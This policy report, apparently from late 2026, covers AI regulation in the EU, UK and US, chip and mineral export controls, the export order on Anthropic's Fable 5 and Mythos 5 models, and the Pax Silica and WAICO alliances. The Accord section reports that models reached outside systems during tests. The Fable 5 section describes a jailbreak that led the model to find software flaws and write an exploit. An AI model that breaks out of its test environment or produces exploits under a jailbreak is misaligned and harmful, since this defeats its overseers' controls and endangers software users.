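### The EU's delay

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing borrowers. The main ones were due to apply from August 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the final law moved most of the rules to December 2027 and gave makers of products such as medical devices and toys until August 2028.

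The European Commission (2025) presented its programme of simpler rules as a way to make the EU economy more competitive. Reuters' *EU to delay 'high risk' AI rules until 2027* (2025) reported that the Commission also hoped to head off criticism from large technology companies. This worry about growth and red tape is broader than the American fear of losing a race to China.

The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay of high-risk AI rules to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities, which made compliance harder than expected. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president who announced the plan, as saying that it was "not about backing down from the rules". Her claim is credible because companies struggle to follow rules without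 standards that explain how. Lawmakers also chose fixed dates, so further delays in preparation would not automatically postpone the rules again.

Lobbying may have contributed too. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) cites a count by two campaign groups, in which 69 per cent of the Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16 per cent with non-governmental organisations. The count is evidence of who had access to officials, but not of what persuaded them.

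The result has critics on both sides. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", because they mainly postpone its requirements. Soares, however, reports that a high-risk system that reaches the market before the new dates stays outside the rules unless its maker significantly changes it, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2030. A company could therefore turn a 16-month delay into a permanent exemption by releasing a product early.

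### Britain's missing bill

Britain had promised an AI law but had not passed one. In July 2024 the new Labour government said it would seek to place legal requirements on developers of the most powerful models. Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*, an opinion article, reports that a draft was due by the end of that year, but that neither the draft nor a consultation promised later had appeared by the spring of 2026.

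The UK government's legislative programme of May 2026 had no AI bill either, according to Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026). Ministers instead proposed "sandboxes" for areas where existing rules slow innovation, in which companies can test AI products under controlled conditions. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports no progress under the new prime minister, Andy Burnham. A Labour MP has introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, but it is unlikely to become law without the government's support.

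The influence of foreign competition is harder to document here than in Washington. The government justifies its plan for sandboxes by citing innovation, without naming a rival. It also wants its legislation to fit into a global approach, which gives it a reason to wait for other countries rather than try to beat them. Waiting can have much the same effect as competing, because no government will legislate if all of them are waiting for a global approach.

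### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. They committed themselves to four layers of control:

- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. Its controls cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from breaking into computer systems in unintended ways.
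- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The clause about breaking into systems followed incidents that summer in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached outside systems during tests. The outside audit goes further than most companies promised after the Seoul summit. But Business Standard notes that the accord has no common auditor or single testing method. The four layers also don't set a level of risk at which a company must stop, though setting one was the central promise of the Seoul commitments.

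The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the measures into law over time, according to the news agency IANS. A company that skipped its audit would face embarrassment, but it could have faced daily fines under the draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June.

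The administration had considered a much stricter system, in which certain frontier models would need government clearance before release, according to May 2026 reports cited by National Law Review. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, compared the idea to the approval of new medicines.

Trump has cited competition when rejecting calls to slow AI development. At the signing, he said the contest would have a winner and a loser, and probably no second place. His case for voluntary audits rested instead on trust in the companies. An audit every six months need not slow a developer much, so the race with China is a weaker argument against legally requiring developers to hire an auditor than against a pause.

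### Whether giving up rules buys security

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for a bargain in which a country gives up safety rules to gain a lead and expects to write better ones later from a position of strength. Abiri argues that this bargain fails on its own terms. It makes sense only if the lead lasts, the rules slow developers enough to matter, and being first brings more security than hasty deployment takes away.

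Abiri cites the shrinking gap between the best American and Chinese models as evidence against a lasting lead. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, the gap fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much computing power. The American lead has probably grown again since then, but it is still only months long. Whether a lead of a few months is worth having depends on how large an advantage the winner would gain.

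The claim that rules slow development only slightly has weaker support. Much of the research Abiri draws on concerns environmental regulation, including a review that found generally small effects on competitiveness. AI developers may differ from car makers, especially if a rule delays the release of a model that will be out of date within months. Abiri also writes that investment flows towards regulated markets, but the article's own figures seem to conflict with this. Private AI investment in 2024 was $109 billion in the lightly regulated United States and $9.3 billion in China.

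Those who favor speed also lack a good measurement. CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but the figure depends on the group's own assumptions about how quickly businesses would adopt AI. It also covers only public finances, not how much of its lead a country would lose by adopting a rule.

Abiri argues that weak oversight makes cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, spreads the ability to make biological weapons after that, and leaves states unable to control AGI in the long run. Because AI capabilities spread between countries, a rival may soon acquire what one country develops in haste.

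The standard reply to calls for slowing down is that a slower country would lose the lead to a worse one. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told Congress in 2023 that pausing American development would "hand over its power" to adversaries with different values. In 2025 OpenAI warned the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. The argument has some merit because a domestic law binds only the developers within its reach. In Gan's model, a limit on risk that only the leader adopts raises the worldwide chance of catastrophe, so some safety rules may not make a country safer.

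But this argument is about pauses and long delays. It doesn't follow that a government should drop duties to publish a safety plan, report accidents or admit an auditor, which take a developer far less time. Abiri is more persuasive about rules of this kind than about rules that would hold back the leader while its rival carried on.

### Binding rules that governments kept

Chinese AI developers work under binding rules, as do developers in Europe, whose regulation Cruz contrasted with American innovation. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register their algorithms, pass security assessments and respect "core socialist values". Competition probably influenced these rules too. Regulators dropped a general licensing requirement from the draft, and the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that their leniency may give Chinese companies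 a short-term advantage. The remaining rules mostly protect political control. China's example therefore shows that a state in a race may accept some delay for something it values, but not that it would do so to prevent a catastrophe.

California's frontier law, which the governor signed in September 2025, deals directly with catastrophic risk. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks like those companies had promised in Seoul, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025, days after Trump's order against state AI laws. The June 2026 draft in Congress would also require a "frontier AI framework", California's term, so the idea has spread from the states to Washington despite the campaign against state laws.

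The EU's delay also left its rules for general-purpose models in place. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to fine general-purpose model providers since August 2026, and the law that delayed the high-risk rules gave its AI Office new powers to inspect some AI systems. These duties apply to American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe, whatever their own governments decide.

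## How export controls on chips and models divide states

The US government has put few binding safety rules on its own AI developers, but since October 2022 it has restricted who abroad may buy the chips that advanced AI runs on. In June 2026 it used the same body of law to stop foreigners from using two American models. Supporters of export controls argue that they protect the American lead and leave more time for safety. The controls also give other states, including allies, a reason to depend less on the United States.

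### How an export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which AI chips to control mainly by their total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power. Nvidia's H100, which many developers use to train models, has a TPP of about 16,000. The rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so a sale from Taiwan to China can require US government permission.

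BIS then decides which transactions need a licence, which can depend on the destination, the buyer or its parent company, or how the buyer will use the item. BIS also announces how it will treat applications. Under a presumption of denial it refuses nearly all, under a presumption of approval it grants most, and under case-by-case review it weighs each one.

Officials cannot follow every chip after it leaves the factory, so enforcement depends heavily on sellers, who must find out who their customers are, keep records and treat evasive answers as a warning. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also put a foreign company on its Entity List, after which suppliers need a licence to sell it American goods.

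Companies and smugglers can get around chip export controls in several ways. A chip maker can design a product that falls just below the limit. Smugglers can send chips through a third country, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* cites an estimate of over 100,000 smuggled Nvidia chips. A Chinese company can try to buy chips through a foreign subsidiary, or it can rent computing power from a data centre abroad without bringing any chips into China.

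### American chip controls from 2022 to 2026

The first controls date from 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips, computers containing them, and chipmaking equipment, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). The bureau said the controls were meant to restrict China's ability to buy or manufacture chips "critical for military advantage".

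These controls restricted chips partly based on how fast they exchange data with one another, so a chipmaker could slow that connection and keep selling. In October 2023, BIS replaced that measure with performance density, which is roughly computing power for a given chip area, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). It also extended licensing requirements to 43 countries to stop chips from reaching China through intermediaries. In December 2024, BIS added high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, and more chipmaking tools to the controls, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

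The Biden administration's last major step was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and for the trained parameters of the most capable closed models. Eighteen allies and partners, including only ten of the EU's 27 members, could receive chips without a licence. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* notes that the administration kept the older controls and warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate American law.

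The announcement caused confusion. Since November 2023, companies with a Chinese parent, wherever they are located, have needed a licence for advanced chips. But Quartz (2026) reports concern that some had bought Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without one, through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 that the 2023 requirement still applied.

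In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* gives 15 January 2026 as the date of the formal change from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, exporters had to check for military users and show that the computing power they sent would be no more than half of what went to American customers.

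The latest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, covers rented computing power. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, where a company headquartered in China, or with a Chinese parent, can access more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance). That is about 750 H100 chips (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). A European data centre could rent 500 H100s to a Chinese developer without reaching the limit, but 1,000 would exceed it, even if the work were split between linked sites.

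The rule also applies after delivery, so a data centre that later takes on a large Chinese customer needs permission. Operators that already have such customers must get permission by 17 February 2027 to keep serving them. BIS will decide case by case, so the rule will not necessarily end all large rentals.

Shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now need a licence too, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there high. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) adds that BIS may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions.

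The rule formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule but is stricter in one respect, because the older rule would have let exporters send a customer 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new limit. Its legal basis is uncertain. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not an export, and a bill to give BIS authority over remote access passed the House of Representatives by 369 to 22 but has not become law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also identifies signs of a split inside the government, because BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the writing of the rule.

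### China's controls on minerals

China dominates the supply of rare earths and produces other minerals needed for chips, batteries and weapons, so it can restrict exports too. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) describes China's December 2024 ban on selling several of these minerals to the United States, which many observers saw as retaliation for the American rules issued that month. China introduced the first of the rare earth controls below after President Trump announced worldwide tariffs.

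| Introduced | Chinese measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Ban on exporting gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US; stricter checks on graphite | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| December 2024 | Ban on exports of civil–military goods to US military users | In force |
| April 2025 | Controls on seven rare earths | China agreed in November 2025 to issue general licences for US users |
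| October 2025 | Wider rare earth controls, also covering some industrial diamonds and battery technology | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| June 2026 | Ban on exports of civil–military goods to ten US companies | Took effect on 22 June 2026 |

China has already used its export controls to win an American concession. In September 2025, BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) reports that BIS suspended the rule in November for one year, and that China suspended its October controls in return.

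China imposed the June 2026 ban in response to the Pentagon's expansion of its list of Chinese military companies. The ban was largely symbolic, according to China Money Network's *China Counters US Export Controls on Rare Earth and Defense Firms* (2026), but its targets included MP Materials, which runs the only active rare earth mine in the United States.

China has so far responded to the November rule on renting only with statements. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) quotes the foreign ministry's criticism, and The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. A week later, the commerce ministry nevertheless extended the suspension of its gallium and germanium ban. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an academy in Beijing, called this a sign of goodwill in Global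 Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). But the extension lasts only two months and ends shortly after the US–China trade truce, so China could quickly restore the ban if the truce is not renewed.

### What the chip controls have achieved

Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years, and that their share had fallen over time. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the computing power available to China at about an eighth of the world's total. The higher figure includes smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. It is the better guide to what they can train now, while Epoch AI's figure is closer to what they would keep if the United States stopped both the smuggling and the rentals.

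Developers that rely on rented computing power have the most to lose. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip to mid-2027. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 is already late, and the new rule could delay it into 2027.

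The new rule explains only part of these delays. Zhipu had fallen behind partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that such defences first slow updates to existing models, while limits on renting computing power affect the long initial training runs for new flagships. The estimates for Moonshot and Zhipu come from unnamed people, and Moonshot's assumes that the company will lose all access, which may not happen under the licensing system.

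The evidence on domestic substitutes is more mixed. Nvidia had about 90 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports that Chinese makers delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025, but that their data-centre chips are five to ten years behind. Forkast puts Nvidia's remaining share at only 8 per cent.

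Market share is a poor measure of whether China is catching up, because Chinese makers gain share whenever Nvidia cannot sell there. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* compares total computing power. It assumes that Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, and four million in 2027. Even then, the computing power Huawei produces would fall from about 5 to 2 per cent of Nvidia's. If each Huawei chip stayed equally powerful, the computing power Nvidia produces would have to grow about twelvefold in those two years, so the forecast depends on Nvidia's growth as much as on Huawei's problems.

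Paul Triolo, a consultant who spoke to VOA, expects 2027 to show whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's platform to Huawei's, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. Chinese developers are also trying to get by with fewer chips. Zhipu says a new design lets its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters.

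It is also hard to know what China would have done without controls. China set targets for domestic chip production in 2015, long before the first controls. In May 2026 the United States approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but Forkast reports that the deals stalled because Beijing had not cleared them. This suggests that selling China more chips would not end its drive for self-reliance, though years of restrictions may be why Beijing no longer wants to rely on an American supplier.

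Some of the disagreement is about what would count as success. Chinese experts cited in the Global Times article *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* say the controls will not stop China's steady progress in AI. The Council on Foreign Relations asks how much more computing power the United States will have than China. China can make steady progress even as its disadvantage in computing power grows.

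### The security case for a longer lead

Computing power limits the size of the model a developer can train and the number of copies it can run. A state with fewer chips can therefore run fewer cyberattacks at once, even with an equally good model, and would get less use out of a model it had stolen. Chips are also easier to control than ideas, because only a few companies can make the best ones and rivals cannot copy them through distillation, as they can with models.

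A longer lead could also make AI safer. A leader two years ahead of its rival can spend an extra year testing a model and still be first, which is impossible with a lead of only a few months. Amodei wants to preserve the American lead for this reason, and the model by Roussel and colleagues gives the argument some support.

Gan's equation for a follower's progress gives a rough estimate of how long chip controls could delay a follower. If the follower's own research is steady, halving its computing power would slow that research by about 30 per cent and raise the time it needs to catch a leader that has stopped advancing from almost 16 months to almost 19. The delay is only three months because this follower makes most of its early progress by copying. It would be longer if the controls had also widened the original gap, or if the leader prevented some of the copying.

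Even a lead of a few months could matter near a dangerous threshold, because evaluators might need that time to find a serious fault. But the lead helps only if the leader uses it for safety work, and export controls cannot ensure that.

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public, while a small group of trusted organisations used the less restricted Mythos 5 to find and fix weaknesses in software.

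Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the government's concern to a report by researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards, that led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and in one case to write code that exploited a flaw. Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (2026) points instead to a jailbreak that someone had posted on X on 10 June.

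The government first tried persuasion. *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* (Bracy) quotes a senior White House official who told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

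On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any foreigner, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could access either model.

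The letter cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on new technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

BIS had never used these powers in this way. The AI Diffusion Rule covered the file of trained parameters that makes up a model, whereas the letter covered the model itself and treated using it over the internet as an export. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. The letter also used a regulation about particular countries to exclude people from every country. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the order exceeded the government's authority.

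Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. In *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, Shamir (2026) thinks it plausible that the government wanted to block Fable 5 for everyone and used export law to do so. The earlier requests to withdraw the model fit that explanation.

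Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could find. No developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so the same standard would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

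Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Several less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and all the models it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts made a similar argument in an open letter, which said that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". The government gave the company no written details of its concern, so outsiders cannot rule out that officials knew more. On the published evidence, foreigners could get almost everything the order denied them elsewhere.

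On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique over 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

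In his letter lifting the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, DW reports. The company also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most advanced models, share information about serious jailbreaks, and provide computing power for joint research. The emergency export order thus led to closer government testing before release, which the White House had asked developers to accept voluntarily ten days before the order.

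### How allies reacted

Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, but this gave Britain no formal say in the order. Al Carns, a Labour MP and former armed forces minister, complained that the model had been "switched off by a foreign government" while British researchers were studying it and hospitals were trying it out.

In France, Bruno Retailleau, a former interior minister running for president, warned that a country dependent on others for technology was "a nation that can be unplugged overnight". Gabriel Attal, another candidate, compared the order to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. President Macron was more restrained and promoted joint work on AI with India.

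Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reports other reactions. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong, but added, "We will have done something wrong if we just accept this". Two members of the European Parliament were harsher. Christophe Grudler accused the United States of holding a "kill-switch" over essential technologies, and Bart Groothuis said Europe needed its own models or would face "digital colonization". Their colleague Aura Salla disagreed, saying Europe was better off without these models because they were a cybersecurity risk.

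Most of the strongest criticism came from legislators, candidates and former ministers, who can speak more freely than governments that still need American technology. The wish for independence also predated the order. Earlier in June, the European Commission had proposed measures to strengthen Europe's chips, AI and cloud services. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said then that Europe could not risk depending on others for the technologies its hospitals and energy grids use. Canada published a strategy with similar aims the same week as the order.

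In *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the French AI and Digital Council interpreted the June order as an extension of the chip controls, meant partly to prevent distillation by Chinese developers. But the stated concern was misuse of the model's cyber abilities, and the government did not need to exclude French hospitals to keep out Chinese laboratories. The council argued more convincingly that hosting American services in French data centres would not protect France from a similar order. The June order bound Anthropic as an American company, wherever its servers were.

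### When denial reduces dependence

Customers can replace a model much faster than a chip. Shamir expected the order to do little economic harm in Europe, because OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.5 was still available and open-weight models were only months behind. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the software company Corridor, said American firms were also rushing to sign backup contracts for open-weight models from other countries. The order lasted less than three weeks, but it gave users a lasting reason to keep a substitute ready, and some of the best substitutes were Chinese.

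Replacing Nvidia's chips takes years and a great deal of money, and China has been trying since before 2022. Chip controls can therefore preserve a lead for some time, even if they make China more determined to escape them. The security case for controlling chips is also stronger than the case for controlling models, because chip controls have limited what China can train, whereas a Chinese model could also have found the flaws that Fable 5 found.

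The United States has responded to China's mineral controls much as China has responded to American chip controls, by trying to build its own supply chain. It has invested in MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, both of which China put on its June list. New mines and processing plants take years to build, so China, too, can use its controls for some time before they become less effective.

The November rule risks alienating countries that are neither rivals nor close allies. A Malaysian or Brazilian data-centre company now needs a licence for chips that an American competitor in the same city can receive without one. Bloomberg reports that Asian data centres have had spare capacity since the restrictions on Chinese customers. If BIS refuses many licences, local companies could turn to Huawei's chips, but BIS warned in 2025 that using them could break American law.

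## How other states respond and which organisations they join

Few countries have developers that can train a frontier model, and fewer can make the chips for one. Most therefore depend on companies in the United States or China, and the June 2026 directive showed how quickly an American decision could cut them off. A government in this position can build its own AI, align with one of the two powers in return for access, or deal with both. Many combine these approaches, and they have also begun to join organisations led by the United States or China.

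### Building sovereign AI

Sovereign AI is computing capacity, models or services that a state can use without another state's permission. States usually achieve it only in part. A hospital that runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers can keep using that copy if relations with China break down, but it may never receive the next version. A government that owns a data centre full of American chips can keep it running for some years, but needs American permission to replace the chips.

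*How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, attributes the push for sovereign AI to a fear that relying on others has become dangerous. AI companies' closer ties with their own governments and armed forces add to the distrust. Governments are willing to pay more, or accept less mature technology, to gain control. Bego thinks smaller countries have better prospects in applying AI than in building frontier models, especially if investors lose patience with expensive models and turn to cheaper open ones. Regions risk ending up with systems that don't work together.

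The EU is spending heavily on AI but still depends on foreign companies. Yurieva, in *Who moves next in the global AI race?*, describes a €200 billion investment initiative and a forecast that spending on European data centres will total €176 billion by 2031. But companies from outside the EU own much of the new infrastructure. Microsoft and Nscale, for example, are building one of the largest sites, in Sines, Portugal. In 2025, private equity and venture capital firms based in the EU also invested almost as much in American AI companies ($6.21 billion) as in local ones ($6.8 billion).

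The European Commission's Technological Sovereignty Package of June 2026 focuses on who controls cloud and AI systems. According to *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*, a newsletter from the German Marshall Fund (GMF), it includes a four-level scale for rating how sovereign and secure these systems are. The aim is to prevent any supplier from having a "kill switch" for sensitive public services. This is a more realistic goal than matching American developers, because sensitive public work is only a small part of what Europeans use AI for. But an agency that rejects an American service still needs another that works well enough, and a rating does not create one. GMF also expects many of the provisions to take effect only after President Trump has left office, so they would offer little protection against another sudden order from his administration.

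South Korea's strength in memory chips gives it bargaining power that most states seeking sovereign AI lack. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) describes it as the world's second-largest chip producer, with a projected share of over 60 per cent of memory chips in 2025. Its sovereign AI strategy includes a 100-trillion-won fund and supports models from companies such as LG AI Research and Naver Cloud. But South Korea still depends on both China and the United States. More than half of its chip exports went to China in 2024, and its companies' factories there need American equipment.

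### Attaching to a leader

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has mostly aligned itself with the United States. In January 2026 it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure the supplies AI needs. The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals* (2026) reports that Saeed Al Hajeri, the Emirati minister who signed, expected faster approval from the American committee that screens foreign investments, as well as access to technology that many countries do not have.

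Varghese reports in *Major move* that the UAE has also signed a multibillion-dollar deal for one of the world's largest data-centre hubs, in Abu Dhabi, using American technology. The UAE contributes money and energy, which are scarce elsewhere, and gets computing capacity much sooner than it could by developing its own chips. Although the hub will be on Emirati soil, the United States can still refuse licences for its chips.

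Other members' experience suggests that aligning with the United States makes the American government more willing to listen to a state but gives that state no right to supplies. Singapore signed the Pax Silica declaration at its launch, but chip shipments there have needed an American licence since November 2026. Britain was also among the first signatories, and it lost access to Fable 5 in June along with everyone else.

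### Dealing with both

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and in July became a founding member of its rival, China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The Astana Times' *Why Kazakhstan’s WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (2026) gives three reasons for joining WAICO: investment, technological cooperation and a say in international standards. Kazakhstan is planning a data centre cluster of up to one gigawatt. It has offered to host WAICO's first meeting and its Central Asian office, and has proposed a "digital bridge" with China for research and technology transfer.

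The United States may not tolerate membership in both organisations for long. In *Интеллектуальное большинство*, an opinion article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Sytnik writes that American officials have drafted a warning that states could be expelled from Pax Silica if they also join WAICO, the Chinese organisation. Nobody else has confirmed the draft, and WAICO's founding agreement does not forbid belonging to both. If the report is accurate, Kazakhstan will probably be the first test of whether the United States will enforce the warning.

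South Korea has dealt with both the United States and China through trade. When the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in 2022 and 2023, the South Korean government obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix supply their Chinese factories with American equipment without a separate licence for each shipment. Tran interprets this as a way to buy time before making expensive and irreversible choices. But in mid-2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might revoke the waivers, which showed that South Korea's room to deal with China depended on American consent.

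### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from an American technology think tank, lists seven original signatories of the initiative's declaration: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026, the declaration had 25 signatories. Members cooperate on critical minerals, energy, chips, advanced manufacturing and data centres, and try to rely less on suppliers that might cut them off. Some governments only observed at first, and Real Instituto Elcano's *Pax Silica* lists Canada, Taiwan and the EU as guests at the launch.

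Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads the Pax Silica initiative, wanted a more agile group than the G7 or the G20, according to ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026). In June 2026, 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI opportunity that supports innovation-friendly regulation. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports that Helberg said at the signing that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". He also announced Pax Pass, a scheme to speed up members' shipments of AI supplies through Panama.

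ABC Color noted that the group was still based on declarations of principle. In November, ten members went somewhat further with the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints. They resolved to set up working groups, with five proposed so far, on innovation policy, the use of AI in key sectors, supply chains, security hubs and the security of AI itself. They also reaffirmed that they would work together to enforce their policies for protecting sensitive technologies from outsiders.

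Enforcement could become the most important part of this work. Ten governments that compare records could catch chip smugglers more easily than one. This cooperation would widen the split with China, but it might also help the United States and its partners monitor where large numbers of chips go. Pax Silica's members have not agreed on any limits on what they may do with those chips.

Chatham House describes the group as a "coalition of capabilities", in which governments exchange economic benefits without necessarily sharing values. Some scholars think that such a coalition could be stronger than one based on values. The EU's membership will test this. It joined in June 2026, after settling a disagreement with France, while trying to become less dependent on the United States. The European Commission says in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) that international cooperation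 will contribute to Europe's technological sovereignty. That is plausible for minerals, since Europe and the United States both want alternatives to China, but less so for cloud services, where Europe worries about relying on an American supplier.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed WAICO in 2025 and hosted its founding in Shanghai a year later. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) records that 29 countries signed the agreement on 16 July 2026. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more that signed at the end of the month: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By 12 August, China's foreign minister was referring to 38 founding members. None of them belongs to the G7 or the EU.

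Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that Chinese lawmakers ratified the WAICO agreement on 6 November. *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (Cao and Sun, 2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson as saying that China was the first country to ratify it and would now work to make the organisation operational. WAICO is therefore still mostly at the planning stage.

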